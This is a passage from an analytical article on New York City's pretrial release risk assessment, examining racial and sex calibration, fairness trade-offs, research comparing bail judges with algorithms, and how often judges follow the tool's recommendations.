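The gap between Black and white people in ROR recommendations fell from 9.4 percentage points to 4.3. The teams estimated that over a year the new tool would recommend ROR for an additional 41,700 Black people, 19,800 Hispanic people and 8,000 white people.

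The racial gap in percentage points tends to shrink when a tool recommends ROR for nearly everyone, and would disappear if it recommended ROR for everyone. A much smaller share of Black people go without an ROR recommendation under the 2019 assessment than under the 2003 one, but the disparity with white people is larger in relative terms. Under the 2003 assessment, 68.3% of Black people and 58.9% of white people did not get the recommendation, a ratio of 1.16. Under the 2019 assessment, the shares are 13.4% and 9.1%, a ratio of 1.47.

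The Black-white gap in false positive rates fell from 15.4 points to 0.9, and the ratio fell from 1.58 to 1.33. The false positive rate is the share of people who attended every court date even though the tool had not recommended them for ROR. However, the teams counted false positives only in the lowest category. Someone with a violent felony charge and a score of 16 doesn't get an ROR recommendation, but does not count as a false positive after attending every date. The two ratios therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

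The false positive rates also leave out people who stayed in jail. Including them, with their imputed outcomes, raises the overall rate from 3.1% to just under 5%. As with the recommendations, the large drop in the rate since the 2003 assessment comes from the cutoff. At the two similar cutoffs in the earlier table, -5 and 16, both scales have a false positive rate of 8.7% among released people. The technical report doesn't give the old scale's results by race at a lower cutoff, so readers can't tell whether the new factors themselves made the tool fairer.

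In practice the Black-white gap in recommendations disappeared. Peterson found that in the first four months the tool recommended ROR for 83.9% of Black people, 83.5% of white people and 85.8% of Hispanic people. White people were the most likely to be in the lowest category, at 12.4% against 10.7% for Black people. Recommendations stayed similar across groups in 2021 to 2023. One possible reason is that the bail reform changed the mix of people CJA scored, perhaps differently for each group. Under the reform, police were to give appearance tickets for many lesser charges, and CJA doesn't interview people who get tickets.

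### Why the tool could not pass every fairness test

Among people released in 2014, 14.5% of Black people, 12.6% of Hispanic people and 9.9% of white people missed court. When these base rates differ, some reasonable definitions of fairness conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for three conditions. (Kleinberg also sat on the Research Advisory Council.) Applied to court attendance, the conditions are:

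- Calibration: among people with an estimated 20% risk of missing court, 20% do miss court, in each group.
- Balance for people who attend: their average estimated risk is the same in each group.
- Balance for people who miss court: their average estimated risk is also the same in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof is short. Let $b$ be a group's base rate, $x$ the average estimated risk of its members who attend, and $y$ the average for those who miss court. Calibration implies that the average estimated risk across the whole group equals the base rate:

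$$(1-b)x + by = b$$

Unless prediction is perfect, this rearranges to

$$\frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The two balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But in the 2014 data, the right side is 0.170 for Black people and 0.110 for white people. If people who missed court had an average estimated risk of 20% in both groups, then among people who attended every date, a calibrated score would have to average 13.6% for Black people and 8.8% for white people.

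This applies to any method of estimating risk, including a judge's intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. New York's tool, with an AUC of .677, is far from perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues take no position on which condition to give up.

The false positive rate is related to the second condition but depends on a cutoff, so the teams could shrink the gap to 0.9 points without equal base rates. For example, a tool that recommended ROR for everyone would have no false positives in any group. The underlying scores can still differ on average between Black and white people who attend every court date. The technical report gives no racial breakdown of errors among people who missed court, so it provides little evidence about the third condition.

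The conflict may have eased since 2014. Rempel, Lu and Monaghan (2026), in *Bail Reform at Five Years*, write that research in the city and statewide has "consistently found" that court attendance does not vary by race or ethnicity. The raw 2014 rates do vary, so "consistently" is too strong unless it refers to studies that control for other differences between people. If the raw rates are now equal, the theorem no longer rules out meeting all three conditions.

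### Calibration by race and sex

The teams put a good deal of weight on calibration, since the new form prints an appearance rate and that rate should mean the same thing for everyone. These are the 2014 rates, with imputed outcomes for people who stayed in jail:

| Score | Everyone | Black | Hispanic | White | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.0% | 92.1% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
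| 23–24 | 89.1% | 88.3% | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| 21–22 | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| 19–20 | 82.3% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 82.8% |
| 16–18 | 76.3% | 75.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 71.6% |
| 12–15 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| 9–11 | 63.0% | 62.3% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 54.1% |
| 7–8 | 56.8% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 46.8% |
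| 4–6 | 49.9% | 48.9% | 52.9% | 47.2% | 51.7% | 42.0% |
| 0–3 | 41.7% | 42.7% | 41.0% | 38.8% | 42.6% | 37.2% |

The scores are well calibrated by race. At every score from 7 up, white people attended court slightly more often than Black people, by 2 to 4 percentage points. The printed rate therefore slightly overstates attendance for Black people and understates it for white people, whereas the usual worry is that these tools understate it for Black people.

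The teams formally tested whether each group's rate was closer to the overall rate for its own score range than to the rate for another range. Among racial groups, only white people with scores of 21 and 22 failed, which affected no recommendations because the next range up also gets ROR. But the test is rather lenient. The rates for some neighboring ranges differ by 8 points, so a group could be off by nearly 4 points and still pass. Black people also make up 56% of the sample, which pulls the overall rate toward their own rate and makes it hard for them to fail.

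Inaccuracy is a clearer problem for women with low scores. The 81% of women who score 19 or above have attendance rates close to men's, but the original form overstated attendance by 4 to 10 percentage points for women who score lower. For a score of 10, it printed a rate of 63 in 100, while the estimate for women in that score range was 54. Unequal base rates can't be the main cause of the overstatement, since 12.6% of released women and 13.0% of released men missed court. More likely, some of the eight factors predict missed dates differently for women than for men.

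To see how much this mattered, the teams built a hypothetical version of the tool that moved women with scores of 18 or lower down one range. Women with scores of 16 to 18 and a nonviolent felony charge would go from ROR to "Consider all options," and women with scores of 12 to 15 would drop to the lowest category regardless of the charge. With the adjustment for white people also applied, this version gave the same recommendation as the real tool for over 98% of people, and the real tool's recommendation was more lenient for the rest.

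The teams did not correct the scores for sex. Doing so would have meant harsher recommendations for women than for men with identical answers, which would be hard to reconcile with a law requiring results free from discrimination by sex. The teams recommended monitoring calibration instead, and the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's validation plan includes tracking results by race, ethnicity and sex. The form introduced in March 2026 still gives a single appearance rate for men and women.

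## Ludwig's research on bail judges, and how judges have used the tool

Ludwig was already studying New York's bail judges when work on the new assessment began. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Ludwig and two co-authors compared the judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions, using data on 758,027 people arrested in the city between 2008 and 2013. A journal version followed in 2018. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a machine-learning method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

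Judges released 48.5% of the people the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These figures don't prove that the judges were wrong, because they might have known the risk and thought jail was worse.

### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that shift, so judges in the same courthouse see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 85 out of 100 people and a strict judge releases 72. If both rank people correctly by risk, the 13 extra people the strict judge detains should be the riskiest of the 85 the lenient judge released.

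Court records show what all 85 did after release, so a researcher doesn't have to guess how a jailed person would have behaved. The researcher can remove the 13 whom the algorithm rates riskiest, then compare how often the remaining 72 missed court dates with how often the strict judge's 72 did. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this method contraction.

The judges did much worse than the algorithm. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0% of people and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates by 32.9%. The stricter judges could also have achieved their 18.7% reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3%.

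Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. To simulate releasing people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute outcomes, as the builders of the 2019 assessment later did. In that simulation, the algorithm could have cut missed court dates by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by about 42% with no more missed dates. The results were similar under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges could see but the data lacked. However, they assume that judges always follow the algorithm, which Kleinberg and colleagues did not expect or propose. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, points out that the simulation also covered only release or detention, not the amount of bail.

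The algorithm did not use race as an input. Kleinberg and colleagues found that an "appropriately done" re-ranking of people by risk could reduce missed court dates and jailing while reducing the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. This does not show that every ranking by risk would achieve all three.

They also trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide. Releasing people in the order this "predicted judge" favored worked much better than the judges' real decisions. When judges departed from their usual practice, for example because of a mood or a defendant's appearance, their decisions tended to be worse. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that risk tools may improve on judges by being more consistent.

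### How the research algorithm differs from the city's tool

| | Research algorithm | 2019 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Studying how well judges predict | Informing judges at arraignment |
| Inputs | Criminal record, current charge and other recorded characteristics | Eight factors from the criminal record and CJA's interview |
| Model | Gradient-boosted decision trees | Logistic regression, rounded to points |
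| People who stayed in jail | Contraction and imputation | Imputation |
| Result | Simulated release or detention | Score, appearance rate and recommendation |

Both projects set aside part of the data for imputation, but the 2019 projections don't include the comparison of lenient and strict judges that made the research findings more convincing.

The simpler model is probably only slightly less accurate than a more complex one. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) used the same source data as the 2017 study to build a more complex model, which averages a random forest with a regularized regression. Its AUC is about .69, compared with .677 for the 2019 assessment. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the large simulated gains arose more because judges ranked people badly than because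 the algorithm was very accurate.

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, a 2018 paper cited in the technical report on the 2019 assessment, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argued that simple scores can be unfair as well as less accurate. They modeled a program that admits people in order of a predicted score, where a simple score gives the same rating to people with different prospects. They proved that for any such score, a more complex one would admit better candidates on average and more people from the disadvantaged group.

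Their second result is that giving different people the same score makes group membership informative, even if it would add no information once you knew everything else about a person. The New York score ignores warrants more than five years old, so someone with a six-year-old warrant and someone who has never had one can both score 25. If old warrants still predict missed court dates and are more common among Black people, then Black people with a 25 will attend slightly less often than white people with a 25. The 2014 attendance rates fit this pattern (92.1% for Black people and 94.6% for white people), though other differences between the groups could also produce it. The theorem guarantees that a better score exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it would be much better.

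### What Ludwig has said about the New York tool

In *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021), Ludwig and Mullainathan write that they "helped develop" the New York tool, a more direct claim of involvement than appears in the technical report. They argue that algorithms in criminal justice have mostly disappointed because people build and use them badly, and present New York as an example of what good design can do.

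Some of their claims for the tool are too generous. They contrast its use of machine learning with the logistic regression behind the Public Safety Assessment, but the New York score also comes from a logistic regression, with a penalty on large coefficients. They say that city government set the release cutoffs, while the technical report presents them as the research teams' choice. They say better identification of high-risk people made more releases possible, but the jump in release recommendations from 35% to 88% came mostly from a lower cutoff.

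Their evidence on race has a similar problem. They compare the old tool's recommendations in 2014 with the new tool's in 2019 and 2020, and report that the gap between Black and white people fell from 9 points to almost zero. That comparison combines the effect of the new tool with a change in who came before the courts. The new tool still left a gap of 4.3 points on the same 2014 cases.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that judges turned nearly equal recommendations into a gap of about 3 points in favor of white people. Judges granted ROR to 72.0% of white people and 69.4% of Black people. Those rates don't account for differences in charges, and the comparison omits Hispanic people, who received ROR most often, at 74.5% according to ideas42.

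Ludwig and Mullainathan don't think judges should always follow an algorithm. An algorithm learns from far more cases than any judge sees, but the judge may know things about a particular case that the algorithm doesn't. They call deciding when to disregard the algorithm the "override problem" and consider it unsolved. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed ways to measure whether overrides add useful information or reintroduce human mistakes.

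### Testing judges for mistakes

Rambachan and Ludwig returned to the 2008–2013 cases to ask how many judges make systematic mistakes about who will miss court. They designed a test that allows for many different preferences, so that it would not count a judge as mistaken merely for being lenient.

In their model, a judge releases a person whose chance of missing court is below some limit. The judge can choose any limit, set different limits for people of different races or ages, and use information that isn't in the data. But within a group such as young Black people, everyone faces the same limit. Sort that group into tenths by predicted risk, and an accurate judge's decisions must satisfy

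$$\max_d r_d \le \tau \le \min_d q_d$$

where $r_d$ is the share of released people in tenth $d$ who missed court, $q_d$ is the share of detained people in that tenth who would have missed court, and $\tau$ is the judge's limit. If released people in one tenth missed court more often than detained people in another tenth could have, no limit can justify the decisions.

Nobody observes $q_d$, the share of detained people who would have missed court if released, but lenient judges' cases give an upper limit. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of 100 people in some tenth, and 9 of them miss court. If all 10 detained people would also have missed court, the total would be 19, the highest possible. A stricter judge with 100 similar people releases 70, of whom 6 miss court. Subtracting those 6 from 19 leaves at most 13 of that judge's 30 detained people who would have missed court, or 43%.

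Rambachan and Ludwig ran the test on the 25 busiest of 265 judges. After a correction for running many tests at once, between 20% and 32% of those judges (five to eight) failed, depending on which characteristics could affect the limit. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, which covers Rambachan's own paper using the same data, quotes a figure of at least 32% "of judges in New York City." That matches the top of the range, but the 25 busiest judges may not represent the whole bench.

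The judges who failed underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk people as more alike than they were. Their clearest mistakes all involved people in the top or bottom two tenths by risk, and most involved Black people. Every judge passed for people in the middle. A risk tool should therefore help these judges most with people at the extremes.

The test depends on an assumption about what judges care about. Suppose a judge learns in court that a defendant is caring for small children alone. The defendant may be more likely to miss a court date, but the judge may also be more reluctant to jail her because of the children. The test could then count a deliberate decision to release her as a mistake. Concern about danger could also distort the results, so Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test assuming that judges weigh missed court dates, nonviolent rearrests and violent rearrests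 separately, and at least 20% of judges still failed.

They then simulated having a statistical rule decide in place of the judges who failed. How well this worked depended on how they weighed the harm of jailing someone who would have come back. The rule improved the worst plausible outcome for most of the weights they tried, but from 0.3 to 0.8 on their scale it left that outcome unchanged or made it worse. They write in their introduction that the rule "weakly dominates the status quo" under a range of assumptions, which is true only outside that range of weights. At the extremes of the scale, the best policy is probably to release or jail nearly everyone, which takes little skill at prediction.

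### A form designed to get judges' attention

ideas42 found that the old assessment was not a scheduled part of the arraignment and that nobody in the room advocated for it. Judges often formed a first impression from the papers and from what they saw, such as whether a relative had come to court, and then looked for reasons to keep or change it. ideas42 also argued that the prosecutor's request was likely to anchor judges' decisions, so that they felt they had to justify departing from it but not agreeing with it.

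The designers tested early versions of a new form with judges and made several changes:

- The form gives the chance that the person will return, not the chance of a missed date, because most people do return.
- It expresses that chance as a count, such as "87 out of 100," which people tend to understand better than a percentage.
- It shows the whole range of scores and the points lost for each factor, so that judges can see where the number came from.
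- It puts the recommendation at the foot of the page, since many judges leaf through their papers by the lower right corner.

The form separates the eight scored factors from other information, such as employment, which judges wanted to keep for other purposes. Including it was a reasonable concession to get judges to read the form, but it also gives them more details to overweight. ideas42 also advised making the recommendation seem "as reliable as possible" by stressing the millions of arraignments behind it, which promotes the recommendation more than it explains risk.

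ideas42 doesn't report how judges' decisions with the new form compared with their decisions with the old one. It also suggested showing judges what later happened to the people they released or detained, because judges grow more confident with experience even if they never learn how accurate they are.

### How often judges follow the recommendations

Judges usually follow an ROR recommendation in misdemeanor cases but usually don't in violent felony cases. *One Year Later* (Rempel and Weill, 2021) gives figures for the tool's first year, and Goh and colleagues cover 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023.

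| Share of ROR recommendations followed | Misdemeanor | Nonviolent felony | Violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to March 2020 | 89% | 67% | 44% |
| Late September to December 2020 | Not given | Not given | 33% |
| 2021 | 84% | 54% | 31% |
| 2023 | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| 2021–2023 combined | 83% | 51% | 30% |

In violent felony cases where the tool recommended ROR, judges ordered supervised release 29% of the time and bail or remand 41% of the time. They agreed with the tool much more often when its result was "not recommended," ordering something other than ROR in 96% of those violent felony cases.

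Goh and colleagues conclude that judges overrate criminal history and unstable housing, because people with past warrants, pending cases or no address were less likely to get ROR even when the tool recommended it. But people with those factors have lower scores and miss court more often than people who score 25, so judges who weighed those factors correctly but wanted more certainty than the tool requires would produce the same pattern.

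But a demand for more certainty can't easily explain how judges treated people with perfect scores. About 96% of people who score 25 attend every date, but judges gave ROR to only 39% of those facing violent felony charges. Judges also followed the recommendation in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases, even though earlier research that Goh and colleagues cite linked felony weapons charges to better attendance. The most likely explanation is that judges are worried about danger.

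Ludwig and Mullainathan warn about this situation, in which an algorithm predicts only one of the things the decision-maker cares about. In principle, New York avoids the problem because the law allows judges to consider only whether a defendant will return to court. But if judges care about danger anyway, a better attendance score won't change many of their decisions on violent charges.

How often judges followed the tool also varied by race. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended ROR, judges granted it to 26% of Black people, 32% of Hispanic people and 43% of white people. The Black-white gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9 after Goh and colleagues controlled for charge, criminal history, borough and other factors. The remaining gap could reflect bias, but the study had only broad charge categories and could not measure the requests judges hear from prosecutors and defense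 attorneys. Across all charges, the Black-white gap after controls was 3 points.

A more basic limit of the study is that Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges looked at the assessment at all. A judge who never reads the form still counts as following it whenever the judge's decision matches the recommendation, which will be often in misdemeanor cases. The differences between boroughs suggest that local habits matter a good deal. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed 72% of ROR recommendations, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island, although they all receive the same form. In Queens, the rate for these cases fell from 50% to 40% between 2021 and 2023.

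### Why the tool's own effect is hard to measure

A study of the tool's effect would need to compare similar cases with and without it. CJA introduced it borough by borough, which could have allowed that comparison, but the rollout took only three weeks. The city opened supervised release to all charges on December 1, 2019, and many courts began applying the new bail law about a month before it took effect. Bail-setting fell sharply between November and January, and any of these changes could have contributed.

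The pandemic then took the tool away for about six months. Rempel and Weill report judges' decisions for four periods of 2020, which can be set against the tool's availability:

| 2020 | Tool in use | Supervised release available | ROR, nonviolent felony | ROR, violent felony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 – March 16 | Yes | Yes | 61.0% | 33.2% |
| March 17 – July 1 | No | No | 88.3% | 55.5% |
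| July 20 – September 30 | No, until a partial return on September 28 | Yes | 54.7% | 22.8% |
| October 1 – December 31 | Yes, except in Staten Island from November 23 | Yes | 60.0% | 26.5% |

ROR rates reached both their highest and lowest points while the tool was gone. In the spring, courts were trying to keep people out of jail because of COVID-19, and judges largely used ROR where they would otherwise have ordered supervised release. By summer, shootings had risen sharply and people were blaming bail reform in news stories.

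The most informative comparison is between the last two periods, when supervised release was available throughout. ROR rose by 5.3 points for nonviolent felonies and 3.7 points for violent felonies after the tool returned. This is consistent with a modest effect, but judges may also have been calming down after the summer. Staten Island offers a cleaner comparison because it lost the tool again in November while the other boroughs kept it, but that comparison covers only a few weeks in the city's smallest borough.

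A randomized trial would avoid these problems. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that the US government requires such trials for new medicines but not for algorithms. New York's law requires validation of a tool's predictions, but a tool can pass that validation without judges reading its predictions.

Over a longer period, the tool has not been enough to raise ROR rates for violent felonies. Rempel and colleagues found that the city's ROR rate in these cases fell by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 25%, while the use of supervised release and other nonmonetary conditions grew from 2% to 34%. Judges set bail less often, but they replaced it with supervision in cases where the tool usually recommends neither.
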